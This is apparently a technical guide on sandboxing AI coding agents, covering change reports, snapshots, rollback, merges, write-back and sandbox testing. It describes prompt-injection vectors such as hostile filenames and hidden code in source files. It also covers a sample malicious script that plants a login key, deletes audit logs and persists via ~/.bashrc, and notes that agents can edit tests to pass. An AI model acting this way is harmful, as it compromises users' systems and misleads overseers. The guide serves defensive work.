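A long report takes up space in every later prompt. If `npm ci` replaces 20,000 files and each path takes 15 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), a full list adds 300,000 tokens. The harness should cap the list, give totals and let the agent ask for the rest.

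File names are untrusted text too. A dependency can include a file whose name contains a line break followed by a fake report entry or an instruction to the agent. When a name contains unusual characters, Git escapes them and puts the name in quotation marks, and a harness should do the same.

### Reporting to the user

At the end of the session, the user needs the net difference between the working copy and the original. Combining the reports for each command would include files that the agent created and later removed. For text files, the user also needs to see which lines changed. These lines can't be recovered from a hash, so the harness has to keep the old contents. The original is enough for this unless the user may edit it during the session, in which case the harness needs a frozen copy.

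In a sample report from YoloFS, a script called `evil.sh` added an attacker's key to the file that controls remote logins, deleted the system's audit log and renamed itself to `~/.bashrc`, which runs whenever the user opens a terminal. All three changes affect files outside the project. A manifest of the repository would have shown, at most, that `evil.sh` was gone. A sandbox that covers only the repository has to prevent writes outside it, because its report can't show them.

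The report should also include any blocked accesses that the sandbox can log and any rules the user relaxed during the session. If the harness skipped directories such as `node_modules`, the report should name them, because the user may otherwise assume that nothing in them changed.

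## Undoing single commands and running attempts in parallel

Suppose an agent in the example repository fixes `src/app.py`, writes two new test files, and then runs a formatter that deletes the `docs` directory and garbles the new tests. The list of changes shows the damage, but with one working copy per session, the only earlier state is the original. The harness can restore `docs` from the original, but not the new tests, which were never in it. Discarding the whole working copy would also lose the fix.

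To avoid this, a harness can save snapshots during the session, though current products differ in how often they do so. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves one before each user prompt, so an agent that runs 50 commands in response to one prompt has only one state to return to. Claude Code's snapshots also miss changes made by shell commands, and they usually can't restore edits made by subagents, which are helper agents the main agent starts.

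*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two other approaches. Cline, a coding agent that works inside an editor, saves the project after file edits and terminal commands, in a git repository separate from the user's. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, can save the project before file edits and before commands it recognizes as destructive. Relying on the agent to recognize destructive commands has the same weakness as the command filters described earlier.

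### Keeping earlier versions of the files

The obvious way to snapshot an overlay is to make the current upper directory read-only and put an empty one on top. Removing the newer layers restores the snapshot. But when a program opens a file that the agent has never changed, the kernel has to search every layer before it reaches the original. *TClone* (2026), which describes a system for cloning live desktop sessions, rejects OverlayFS for this reason.

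Zhong and colleagues measured the effect by repeatedly overwriting ten files and taking a snapshot each time. As snapshots accumulated, OverlayFS and BranchFS took longer to create files and to read untouched ones. OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because its mount options must list every layer, and the list became too long for the kernel. With one snapshot per command, an agent that runs 200 commands could reach that limit a quarter of the way through its session.

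YoloFS avoids the slowdown by keeping only the current state in the kernel's override tree and recording history in the journal. A snapshot adds a numbered marker to the journal and starts a new generation. Each file in the store has the number of the generation in which it was created. When a program opens a file from an older generation for writing, YoloFS creates a new version and keeps the old one. To return to a snapshot, YoloFS replays the relevant journal records to rebuild the override tree as it was at that marker, then installs the tree in the kernel.

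Going back adds a marker too and erases nothing, so the agent can change its mind. In the following example, segment 0 is the part of the journal before marker 1, segment 1 is the part between markers 1 and 2, and so on:

| Event | Marker added | Segments that make up the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| A command fixes `src/app.py` | 1 | 0 |
| A formatter rewrites twelve files | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| The agent returns to marker 1 | 3 | 0 |
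| A command formats one file by hand | 4 | 0 and 3 |
| The agent decides the formatter was right and returns to marker 2 | 5 | 0 and 1 |

The last step would not work with an ordinary rollback in ZFS, a file system that discards everything newer than the snapshot it restores.

YoloFS did not slow down in the snapshot test, though committing takes longer as the number of snapshots grows. Old versions also take up space. If 50 commands each add a line to a 100 MB log, and a snapshot is taken after each command, the store would hold about 5 GB.

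Returning to a snapshot also undoes every later command. No later work is lost if the agent notices the damage immediately, which is why YoloFS reports changes after each command. If the agent notices damage from command 5 only after command 20, it has to redo commands 6 to 20 or repair the files manually.

An undo log can reverse one command without reversing the others. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose one in *NaSh* for a shell that takes requests in plain English. They call it an inverse overlay because commands change the real files and a separate layer keeps the old versions. To undo a command, the shell copies back the old versions of the files that command changed. Programs read the current files directly, so a long history takes up disk space but doesn't slow them down.

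Undoing a single command is difficult because later commands may depend on it. If command 9 changed the same file as command 5, NaSh could detect the conflict from version numbers and ask the user. A dependency would be harder to detect if command 5 installed a package and command 9 installed another that needs it, because the two commands may have changed different files.

NaSh is a design without measurements. It changes the user's files immediately so that other programs can use the results. A copy-on-write harness could still use an undo log inside the working copy. The log would protect one command's work from another's, and the original would stay unchanged.

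DeltaBox keeps the stacked layers but removes the need to remount them. Ordinary OverlayFS accepts its list of layers only at mount time, and unmounting fails while a program has a file open on the mount. Dong and colleagues found that restarting the agent's process to release its files took 0.4 to 17 seconds. They added a call to OverlayFS that changes the list while programs keep running. During a rollback, this call takes 0.19 ms. If a program then writes to a file it opened before a snapshot, the kernel first copies the file into the new top layer, so the snapshot stays intact.

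This call also avoids the limit on mount options. In DeltaBox's tests, stacks worked up to OverlayFS's own maximum of 500 layers. Deep stacks still slow down lookups, but DeltaBox adds a layer only when files have changed. Its stacks never exceeded 15 layers in the main experiments.

### Processes that remember deleted files

Restoring files does not change what running programs hold in memory. Suppose the agent keeps a Python session open, creates `src/helpers.py`, imports it, and then returns to a snapshot from before the file existed. The session can still call the functions in `helpers.py` because Python has already loaded them. A check that uses those functions succeeds in that session but fails in a new process.

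The simplest remedy is to let no process outlive the command that started it. *TenonAgent* (2026), which describes a way to run more agent sandboxes than fit in memory, sets out when a system can safely shut down a sandbox and rebuild it from its files:

- The conversation and the task's progress are stored outside the sandbox.
- Each action runs in a new process and doesn't rely on a server, connection, shell session or interpreter left over from an earlier one.
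- Everything that has to last is in designated directories.
- All of the last action's processes have ended, and the controller has recorded the outcome.

If a task needs a background server, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running. File snapshots are enough for the example task as long as the harness starts each command separately. The task then meets all four conditions, because `pytest` reloads the source files on every run.

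The agent's conversation may also no longer match the files. Cline lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. If the user restores only the files, the conversation may still contain a passing test result for code that is no longer there. Wu and colleagues show that this can be a security problem when the outdated result is from a malware scan. If the user restores the conversation too, the agent loses its record of the failed attempt and may repeat it.

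*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that keeps the conversation and, after each rollback, adds a note about the restored state and what happened the last time the agent continued from it. A harness should add such a note and rerun any check whose result the agent still relies on.

### Saving processes together with files

Some tasks need a long-running process, such as a debugger or an interpreter that has loaded a large index. If the harness has not saved that process, returning to an earlier state means restarting the program and repeating the agent's earlier commands. When Dong and colleagues did this, it took an average of 14.2 seconds. Repeating the commands took 51% of that time, restarting the agent and loading its indexes took 45%, and copying files took only 4%.

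DeltaBox saves the agent's process with `fork`, the system call that duplicates a process. The duplicate shares the original's memory until one of them writes to it, so the call is fast even for a large process. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox waits for the agent's process to finish its action, duplicates it and freezes the duplicate as a template. It also freezes the current file layer. In the background, the tool CRIU writes the process's state to disk as a backup. To return to a checkpoint, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches the file layers and duplicates the template. The new process starts its next command only after the files and memory are in place.

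Dong and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. The agent searched a tree of possible fixes and went back whenever a branch looked unpromising. Each search averaged 26 checkpoints and 28 rollbacks. The researchers compared DeltaBox with E2B and CubeSandbox, which save whole virtual machines. The last column compares the total run time with the time for model responses and commands alone.

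| System | Checkpoint | Rollback | Relative run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | 1.01 to 1.02 |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | 1.64 to 1.86 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | 1.74 to 2.04 |

DeltaBox does its 10.83 ms of checkpoint work while the model produces its next response, so the agent doesn't wait for it. Saving and restoring states took 39% to 51% of the run time with E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. Most of the gain comes from not pausing and restarting a virtual machine, since handling files took at most 11% of the time of any operation in E2B and CubeSandbox.

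An ordinary coding session restores an earlier state far less often than a tree search does, but taking a checkpoint after every command still slows the session down. At E2B's rate, 200 checkpoints would add about three and a half minutes.

DeltaBox's speed depends on `fork`, which copies only one thread, so DeltaBox moves the connections to the model into a separate process. If the agent has other threads or child processes running at a checkpoint, DeltaBox has to restore from the CRIU backup instead. Templates also take up memory, which grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints when nothing limited them. DeltaBox can delete old templates, after which a rollback takes about 9 ms. It can also skip full checkpoints after read-only commands such as `grep`. Its file layers cover only the task's repository, so a rollback doesn't restore files elsewhere in the virtual machine. DeltaBox also needs a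 modified OverlayFS module.

Any harness could also use fast snapshots to keep files created by tests out of the list of changes. DeltaBox takes a checkpoint before it runs the tests, records the result, and then restores the checkpoint. This removes the tests' caches and temporary files, so the list contains only the agent's own edits.

Planarian gets much of the same benefit without changing the kernel. It runs commands in a container, takes a ZFS snapshot of the container's files, and uses CRIU to save only the memory that has changed. With a snapshot after every tool call, it added 1% to the run time of nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% to that of 16 build and configuration tasks. Saving a full copy of the container's state each time added 20% and 59%, respectively. Planarian requires the sandbox's files to be on ZFS.

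Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, copy live processes differently, by extending gVisor, the user-space kernel described earlier. Because gVisor itself keeps track of the container's processes, files and connections, the extended runtime can duplicate all of them, including multithreaded programs, without root privileges or changes to the host's kernel. The copies share memory and files copy-on-write, with reflinks for the files if the disk supports them.

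The tests used chip-design software, which takes far longer to start than most programming tools. Saving a prepared session to disk and loading it into a new process took 86.5 seconds, while duplicating the container took 1.03 seconds. Six sessions that had each done some work used 27.9 GB of memory when loaded separately and 12.2 GB as copies. An idle copy can be paused to free the processor, or its private memory can be moved to disk.

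These savings would be much smaller for the example repository, because duplicating a test runner that starts in a second or two saves little time. gVisor can also slow down builds, which the chip-design tests didn't measure. TimeTravelContainer makes more sense for a project whose tests need a large database already loaded in memory.

### Several attempts from the same state

A harness can also start several agents from one state and keep the best result. Wang and Zheng designed BranchFS for this, with a cycle they call fork, explore and commit. BranchFS creates several branches of a parent directory, which becomes read-only while they exist. Each agent works in its own branch and can't see the others' changes. To commit a branch, BranchFS applies the branch's deletions to the parent and then copies the changed files there. To abort a branch, it deletes the branch's layer without changing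 the parent or the other branches.

In BranchFS, the first branch to commit invalidates all the others. Wang and Zheng chose this rule because the parent has changed since the other branches started, so combining them would require merging. The rule works well when any passing fix is acceptable. Otherwise, a quick patch that hides the bug can be committed before a slower one that removes it. BranchFS's companion Python library therefore includes a mode that waits for all attempts and commits the one with the highest score. The harness should compute that score with its own copy of the tests, since an agent can edit the tests in its branch.

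A branch can have branches of its own, and each commits only to its immediate parent. To leave the original unchanged, a harness can create one branch for the session and start the attempts from there. The winning attempt then commits to the session's branch, and the user still decides what reaches the original.

Creating a branch takes about 0.3 ms whatever the size of the repository, as mentioned earlier. The time to commit one depends on the amount of changed data: 0.3 ms for 1 KB, 0.5 ms for 100 KB and 2.1 ms for 1 MB. The alternative is a plain copy for each attempt. For four attempts at the failing test, the estimates below scale up the copying times in *Aegis OS* to the example's 21,000 files and 480 MB:

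| | Four full copies on ext4 | Four reflink copies on btrfs | Four BranchFS branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to create | 1 to 3.6 s | about 0.8 s | about 1.2 ms |
| Disk space before any edits | 1.92 GB | at most 84 MB | almost none |
| File access | normal speed | normal speed | slower, through FUSE |

BranchFS saves at most a few seconds here, about as long as a few model responses. Its slower file access could easily add more than that to a build, so plain copies, preferably made with reflinks, are the better choice for four attempts. After the tests run, the harness keeps one directory and deletes the rest.

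Layers become more attractive as the number of states grows. A tree search with 26 checkpoints would need about 12.5 GB for full copies of the example repository, and making them would take 7 to 23 seconds.

Attempts with separate files can still interfere with each other. One agent might run `pkill pytest` to stop its own stuck test and also kill the other agents' tests. Wang and Zheng propose a Linux system call, `branch()`, that would create the branches and isolate their processes in one step, but they have not built it. For now, the harness can start each attempt in its own PID namespace, as the `bwrap` command shown earlier does. It also has to divide the machine's memory among the attempts.

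### What no snapshot restores

Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email, withdraw a package that other people have already downloaded, or undo a change to a remote database. DeltaBox, BranchFS and TimeTravelContainer all leave such effects in place. Some requests, such as downloading a dependency, are harmless to repeat. For the rest, either the remote service has to provide a way to undo them, or the harness has to hold each request until someone approves it.

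Planarian can undo some database changes by sending further requests. A proxy between the agent and the database saves the old rows before each change and records which rows the change affected. During a rollback, the proxy restores or deletes those rows, starting with the most recent change. It blocks any request it can't reverse. On 50 database tasks, this method and the local snapshots together added 3% to the run time. The method assumes that nobody else is using the same data. If a customer places an order based on a price the agent has changed, restoring the old price doesn't cancel the order.

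Rolling back can also cause an external action to happen twice. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the harness then restores the files and conversation from before the payment. The agent has no record of having paid, so it may pay again, as Wu and colleagues demonstrated with one agent framework. The harness should keep its log of external actions outside the state it restores, and show the agent the relevant entries after every rollback.

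Parallel attempts multiply these effects. In the example repository, the tests call a paid service, so four attempts would call it four times as often, and deleting three of the working copies would not refund the charges. Planarian doesn't let a duplicated sandbox use a remote service that can only reverse changes one by one, because one attempt's changes would interfere with another's. In the example, the harness could give all four attempts a fake version of the service, then run the tests once against the real service on the attempt it chooses.

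## Reviewing changes and writing them back

Until the user accepts a result, the agent's bad edits affect only a working copy that the harness can delete. After write-back, the user's editor, build tools and git handle a changed file like any other, and any code in it can run outside the sandbox with the user's privileges. The program that copies the files back also has those privileges, so it must treat everything in the working copy as untrusted.

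### The procedure

1. Stop every process that the agent's commands started.
2. Freeze the working copy with a snapshot or a read-only mount, so that nothing can change between the review and the write-back.
3. List the net differences between the frozen copy and the baseline, which is the state of the original when the session began. Leave out files the harness added itself, such as a dummy `.env`.
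4. Run the project's checks inside the sandbox, on a duplicate of the frozen copy, since tests leave files behind.
5. Show the changes to a reviewer in a program the agent can't control.
6. Compare the original with the baseline. If the original has changed, merge the two sets of edits and return to step 4, because nobody has tested or reviewed the merged files.
7. Save the old version of every file that is about to change, then apply the changes.
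8. Keep the saved versions and the working copy until the user has worked with the result for a while.

Curiosity's *Building an agent sandbox*, a guide to a shell library for agents, recommends running the checks before the review and handing over only changes that pass. The reviewer then doesn't waste attention on code that doesn't compile. The harness should run its own copy of the tests, as it should when scoring parallel attempts.

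A reviewer's approval should apply only to the changes they saw. A harness can compute a hash of the whole change set, show the changes, and refuse to apply any set whose hash differs. The diff viewer should print control characters as visible text, since a terminal might otherwise interpret them and hide a line. It should also ignore the working copy's git settings, which can make git run a program.

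Symbolic links in the original repository are another hazard. Suppose the example repository's link is called `data`, and the harness replaced it in the working copy with a real directory because the tests needed the contents. If the agent edits `data/users.csv`, copying that file back to the same path would follow the original link and change a file outside the repository. The write-back program should refuse to write to any path that passes through a link.

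### When the original has changed

If the user edits `src/app.py` while the agent works on its own version, copying the agent's file back silently erases the user's edit. The same happens when two agents start from the same baseline and the harness writes back both results.

In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) measured how often agents' changes conflict by using git to merge pairs of pull requests that agents had open at the same time, one pair per repository. Of the pairs by the same agent product, 19.8% conflicted, compared with 41.7% of pairs by different products. Many conflicts involved whole files. In 26.8% of the conflict reports, one side had edited a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1% both had created the same file with different contents. A pull request can stay open for days, so an hour-long session should conflict with the user's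 edits less often.

The harness has to decide which changes to the original repository should stop a write-back. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares three kinds of guard for agents whose data may change before they act: refuse after any change, refuse after a change to something the agent read, or test a specific condition. In a repository, refusing after any change would block a finished fix just because the user had saved `notes.txt`. Refusing after a change to something the agent read is little better, because one test run can read hundreds of files.

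*StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a versioned workspace for office documents. The system checks only the file that each operation would change. If the file's hash no longer matches the recorded one, the system marks the operation as stale and leaves it for the agent or a reviewer to resolve. This prevents lost edits but misses changes to other files that the agent's code depends on. A harness can catch many of the resulting errors by merging the edits and running the tests on the result.

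### A three-way merge on one file

A three-way merge compares both edited versions of a file with the baseline. Suppose four lines of `src/app.py` have changed, with unchanged lines between them:

| Baseline | Original now | Working copy | Merged file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `TIMEOUT = 10` | `TIMEOUT = 30` | `TIMEOUT = 10` | `TIMEOUT = 30` |
| `return sum(p)` | `return sum(p)` | `return round(sum(p), 2)` | `return round(sum(p), 2)` |
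| `LOG = "info"` | `LOG = "debug"` | `LOG = "debug"` | `LOG = "debug"` |
| `RETRIES = 3` | `RETRIES = 5` | `RETRIES = 1` | conflict |

Only the user changed the timeout and only the agent changed the sum, so the merge keeps both edits. The user and the agent made the same change to the log level. They changed the retries differently, so a person or the agent has to choose which change to keep.

Without the baseline, a program comparing the two current versions would find timeouts of 30 and 10 but couldn't determine whether the user had raised the value or the agent had lowered it.

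Git marks a conflict by writing both versions into the file, between marker lines such as `<<<<<<<` and `>>>>>>>`, as *Merge-Bench* (2026) explains. The harness should put these marked files only in the working copy, where the agent can resolve the conflict and rerun the tests.

Comparing lines can also produce false conflicts. In an example from *MergirafSemi* (2026), two developers each add an unrelated method at the same place in a class. Git reports a conflict, although the program needs both methods and their order doesn't matter. Merge tools that parse the code can avoid some of these conflicts.

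### A clean merge that breaks the program

A merge without conflicts can still produce a broken program. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, describe a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, which keeps prices in memory, and makes the existing update function remove outdated entries from it. Another agent, starting from the same baseline, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. The edits don't overlap, so they merge cleanly, and this happens:

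| Action | Price in the database | Price in the cache | Price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Change it to 80 with the bulk update | 80 | 100 | |
| Look it up again | 80 | 100 | 100, which is wrong |

Each change works on its own. To catch the error, a test has to look up a price, run the bulk update and look up the price again, and neither agent had a reason to write that test.

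Nobody knows how often changes that work separately fail when merged. Xia and colleagues gave a model the tasks behind 417 pairs of real pull requests to Django, a web framework, and merged its solutions. Only one of 834 runs contained a test that passed with each change alone and failed with both. But the developers had already reviewed those pull requests and may have made them compatible. On tasks where the researchers changed a function that the agent had to use, 105 of 108 runs failed. *CodeCRDT* (2025) describes a system that merges agents' edits character by character without reporting conflicts. A manual check of 60 of its runs found problems such as duplicate declarations in roughly 5% to 10%, though the rate varied widely between tasks.

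In the constructed Django tasks, giving the agent a short, accurate description of the other change fixed 89 of the 108 runs. Before asking the agent to finish, a harness can similarly give it a diff of what the user changed during the session.

### How *Aegis OS* merges

*Aegis OS* describes a write-back that combines these steps. The runtime keeps a baseline beside each agent's working copy. When the agent asks to commit, the runtime first merges any new edits from the original into the working copy. It can then run a verification command inside the sandbox. If the command fails, the agent gets the error messages and the original stays unchanged.

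The merge has two phases. In the first, the runtime examines every created, changed and deleted file without writing to the original. If the original file still matches the baseline, the runtime prepares the agent's version. Otherwise it tries a three-way merge. If there is even one conflict, the runtime stops the whole commit and returns the conflict's line numbers to the agent. In the second phase, the runtime writes the prepared files.

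The paper tests the verification command on a small Rust program. One agent renames a function at the top of a file while another adds a call to the old name further down. The edits merge cleanly, but the result doesn't compile. The command, which ran the Rust compiler, caught the error in all ten trials. The trials show that the mechanism works, but because they repeat one scenario, they don't show what share of broken merges a compiler would catch. It would miss some, such as the merge in the price cache example.

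According to the paper, a quick compiler check takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and a full test suite on a large repository takes seconds to minutes. The user can save another edit while the check runs. The first phase then merges that edit too, but the paper describes only one run of the verification command. A harness that adopts this design should run the command again whenever the later merge combines anything.

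### Why applying many files isn't atomic

An operation is atomic if it either happens completely or not at all. Ordinary file systems can replace one file atomically, by renaming a finished new version over the old one, but they can't do this for a group of files. If the computer crashes after the harness has replaced 12 of 25 files, the original repository contains only part of the change. A development server that watches the directory may also rebuild the program from a mixture of old and new files.

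Checking all the changes before writing any of them removes one cause of partial changes. When the developer of Aegis OS turned that check off, the runtime applied only part of each of the ten test commits that contained a conflict. The paper calls the final write atomic, but the tests don't include a crash or a full disk during that write.

A harness can make writing changes back nearly atomic by keeping a journal. It first copies each new file to a temporary name in the directory where the file belongs, so a full disk causes an error before any real file has changed. It then saves the old versions and writes a list of the planned changes before renaming the new files into place. Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues that stages an agent's changes, keeps a similar list. After a crash, Cordon finishes applying the changes if the stored files and their destinations still match the list,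 and otherwise restores the earlier state.

The order of the changes also matters. If the agent has swapped the names of two files, moving either one directly would overwrite the other. Zhong and colleagues explain that YoloFS moves such files to temporary paths first. If the agent has replaced a directory with a file of the same name, the harness has to move the directory away before putting the file there.

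The harness can also use git to store the accepted changes as a commit on a new branch. The branch appears in a single step because git writes the contents first and then updates one pointer. The user's files don't change until the user merges the branch, and the old version stays in the history. Docker's clone mode works similarly. This approach covers only files that git tracks, and the later merge still updates the user's files one by one.

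Undoing a write-back needs the same care as applying it, because the user may have edited some of the files since. The harness should restore a file's old version only if the current version still matches what the harness wrote. Otherwise, it should merge the undo with the user's edits.

### Files that run code later

Some changed files can run code before the user knowingly starts the program. Docker lists several kinds of these files and advises users to treat an agent's changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. Aegis OS has a similar list of guarded paths, and changes to them always need a person's approval, even when the user has allowed other commits in advance.

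| Files | What runs them | On Docker's list | Guarded by Aegis OS |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.git/hooks/` | committing, pushing and other git commands | yes | yes |
| `Makefile`, `package.json` | building or installing | yes | yes |
| `.github/workflows/`, `.gitlab-ci.yml` | pushing to the server | yes | yes |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | opening the project in the editor | yes | yes |
| `.claude/settings.json`, `.codex/config.toml` | starting a coding agent | yes | no |
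| `.envrc` | entering the directory, if the user has the tool direnv | no | yes |

The workflow files configure continuous integration (CI), which builds and tests the project after a push. CI usually runs on a server instead of the user's machine, but that server may hold the keys for publishing the software.

Git hooks are easy to miss because they are inside `.git`, which `git diff` never shows. The simplest protection is to leave `.git` out of the write-back and transfer any commits with `git fetch`, which doesn't copy hooks or settings.

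The gaps in the table suggest that a harness should combine several lists. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, for instance, blocks writes to `.mcp.json` (which can start MCP servers), git hooks, and Claude Code's own commands. On Linux it builds the list of blocked paths at launch, so it doesn't protect a repository that the agent clones during the session. Checking the change set at write-back avoids this problem, because by then the harness has every path.

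Even a complete list of special files would miss malicious code in ordinary source files. A hostile instruction could make the agent hide code in `src/app.py`, and the code would run the next time the user started the tests outside the sandbox. *Aegis OS* acknowledges this risk and suggests reviewing the diff or continuing to run builds in the sandbox. Installed dependencies carry the same risk, and 20,000 files of them are too many to review. If the agent has added a package, the harness can write back only the file that lists the dependencies and let the user install them again from the registry. The reviewer then has to check only one new package name and version, though installing the package can still run its scripts.

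### One review or many prompts

Reviewing at write-back greatly reduces the number of interruptions. *Aegis OS* estimates the effect from the logs of 52 real coding sessions with 28,087 tool calls, by counting how many prompts different rules would have caused:

| Rule | Prompts | Share of tool calls | Average per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change | 14,974 | 53.3% | 288 |
| Allow edits in the project and listed commands | 8,016 | 28.5% | 154 |
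| Ask at each commit to the original | 1,397 | 5.0% | 27 |
| Let commits through for a limited time after one approval | 315 | 1.1% | 6 |

The last two rules reduce prompts by 90.7% and 97.9% compared with asking before every change, but few users work that way. Compared with the rule that allows ordinary edits and listed commands, the reductions are still 83% and 96%. All the sessions came from one organization, and no users tried the different rules, so the figures measure interruptions, not safety.

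An average of 27 prompts per session also means the sessions didn't end in one big review. Each of these prompts takes more effort to answer than a command prompt. In another experiment, the paper assumes that a person needs 5 seconds per prompt. At that rate, 14,974 prompts take about 21 hours. The same time spread over 1,397 reviews allows 54 seconds for each, and carefully reading a diff across several files usually takes longer. Reviews give the user better information and fewer interruptions, but they may not save any time.

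The 97.9% figure carries more risk, because most of those commits reach the original without review. Aegis OS still prompts the user about changes to its guarded paths, but a bad change to a source file would go through. A user who wants fewer prompts can instead give the agent larger tasks, as long as each diff stays short enough to read.

A long diff can lead users to accept changes carelessly, just as a long series of prompts can. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests with secretly destructive commands, a deployment script copied the source code to another directory and then deleted `src`. The agent noticed the deletion and considered it normal, so only the user's review could have caught it. The experiment had no human reviewers, so nobody knows how many would have objected. A reviewer could easily miss "Deleted: `src/`" among hundreds of cache files, though it would be hard to overlook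 at the top of a short list.

The harness can make risky changes easier to notice by first listing deletions and files that can cause code to run later, and asking for a separate decision on each group. It should also let the user accept only some of the changed files, then rerun the checks with only those changes applied, since part of a fix may not work without the rest.

### Holding back messages and requests

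A working copy delays changes to files, but emails and requests to servers are normally sent at once. Cordon, a system by Chen and colleagues, delays these too. When the agent calls a tool that would send a message, Cordon stores the call in an outbox with its destination, its contents and a record of the earlier results it was based on. Cordon releases the call only after checking the whole task.

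The Cordon paper describes an agent that investigates a server failure. It reads logs that happen to contain an API key, summarizes them, writes a note and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable by itself. A filter on the message might miss the key if the agent has encoded or reworded the text, but Cordon's record still connects the message to a file containing a secret. Cordon can then ask the user about that message or cancel the whole task, including the file changes.

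Cordon applies file changes and releases messages separately, because it can restore a file but can't recall a message. After a crash, it resends a message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. If the outcome is unclear, it leaves the decision to a person.

In 45 workflows that the researchers designed to be risky, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while existing kinds of defense stopped 14. When the user approved each request, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, including the wait for approval. All 45 workflows needed an approval, so the test doesn't show how often Cordon would interrupt ordinary work. On two sets of harmless tasks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

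Cordon can hold only actions that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. It cannot control a plugin that contacts a server directly. Once Cordon has released a message, it can only keep a record for whoever has to repair any damage.

The outbox also doesn't work for a request whose answer the agent needs. It can hold a `git push` or a message to the team until the user has accepted the files, but the example repository's tests can't pass or fail without the paid service's reply.

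## Testing a sandbox before relying on it

A mistake in a sandbox's configuration, such as a missing mount option or a misspelled path, produces no error until a command does something the sandbox should have blocked. The builder therefore has to test the sandbox by running such commands on purpose.

### Preparing the tests

These tests do real damage if the sandbox fails, so the builder should run them in a virtual machine or on a spare computer, with a duplicate of the example repository standing in for the original. The duplicate needs a few additions:

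- Dummy secrets, each a different long random string. One goes in `.env`, one in a file in the home directory, and one in an environment variable of the harness. If a string leaks, the builder can tell which of the three it came from.
- A file with known contents in the directory behind the symbolic link.
- A small web server on another machine that the builder controls and that logs every request.

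Before the first test, the builder hashes every file in the original repository, including those in `.git`, and the file the link points to. The hashes have to stay outside the sandbox. No editor or shell prompt that shows Git status should be open on the original, because even `git status` can rewrite Git's index and cause a false alarm.

A script should run the test commands, not a model, because a model might refuse or pick a milder command. The original repository could then be unharmed even if the sandbox doesn't work. Each test should also start from a fresh working copy, as in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, so that one test's leftovers can't affect the next.

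### The test list

| Test | What to do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive run | Delete every file in the working copy. In a fresh copy, repeat with the original's full path | All hashes of the original are unchanged |
| Outward link | Write to the file behind the symbolic link, then try again through a new link made inside the sandbox | An error, or a change that exists only in the layer. The outside file's hash is unchanged |
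| Dummy secrets | Print `.env`, the file in the home directory and all environment variables | None of the strings appears in the output, the harness's log or the next prompt |
| Forbidden host | Request a page from the test server, once through the proxy and once directly | Both requests fail, and the server's log is empty |
| Full disk | Write to one file until an error occurs | Writing stops at the configured limit, and the user can still save a file in the original |
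| Full memory | Start several processes that exceed the limit only in total | The kernel kills a process in the sandbox, and the rest of the machine stays responsive |
| Background process | Start a process that adds a line to a file every second, then end the command | The process is gone before the harness lists the changes |
| Edits to the original | As the user, edit a file the agent left alone, a distant line in a file it changed, and a line it changed | The first two edits survive write-back. The third causes a conflict, and the harness writes nothing |
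| Interrupted write-back | Kill the harness partway through, then restart it | The original is entirely in its old state or entirely in its new one |
| Cleanup | Delete the working copy | The hashes of the original and the outside file are unchanged |

The edits need three separate sessions, because the conflict would otherwise stop the harness from writing back the other two.

In the network test, the builder has to check the server's log, because a command inside the sandbox can fail with an error even when its request reached the server and only the reply was lost. If the test server has its own domain, the builder can also log name lookups, which can carry data out even when the connection fails.

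Testing an interrupted write-back takes many runs, because a harness that replaces 25 files can stop before the first replacement or after any of the 25. A debugging option that makes the harness exit after a chosen number of files covers all 26 cases. Abruptly stopping the whole virtual machine simulates a power cut more closely than killing the harness does, because the kernel still writes what it holds in memory after the harness exits.

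The correct result can also depend on how far the task had got when it was interrupted. Chen and colleagues specify that, after a crash, Cordon cancels a task that had not started running commands, refers one that stopped in the middle of a command to a person, and repeats the checks on one that was being checked. Their published results cover undoing a failed step but not recovering from a crash. Neither YoloFS nor Aegis OS comes with results for an interrupted write-back, so a builder can't rely on anyone else's figures for these cases.

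### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

A sandbox that can't run anything will pass every test of what it blocks. This happened during the development of Aegis OS. On Linux, the sandbox mounted an empty `/tmp` over the directory that held the working copies, so the attack commands had no workspace to run in. According to *Aegis OS*, two categories of attack failed for this reason, and the benchmark wrongly recorded them as blocked. The benchmark also made the opposite mistake, counting a sandbox as compromised when it had only failed to reach its own proxy.

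The remedy is to pair each forbidden action with a similar one that should work. Wang and Zheng did this in their ten checks of Sandlock:

| Subject | Should fail | Should work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | outside the permitted directories | inside them |
| Writing a file | outside the permitted directories | inside them |
| Network connection | to an unlisted address | to a listed one |
| Private directory | from a stage without access | from a stage with access |
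| Process limit | starting more than the limit of 4 | |
| Memory limit | requesting more than 64 MB | |

All ten checks gave the results the rules required. This is good evidence that the basic rules take effect, but the test is small. None of the checks involves a symbolic link, a leftover process or Sandlock's copy-on-write layer. The memory check also covers only the ordinary way of requesting memory. Wang and Zheng say that Sandlock doesn't count some memory growth, such as that of a program's main stack.

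Another way to find empty passes is to switch off one protection and confirm that the matching test now fails. The builder can remove `--unshare-net` from the `bwrap` command shown earlier and repeat the network test. The request should now reach the server. If it doesn't, something else, perhaps a firewall on the test machine, was already blocking it.

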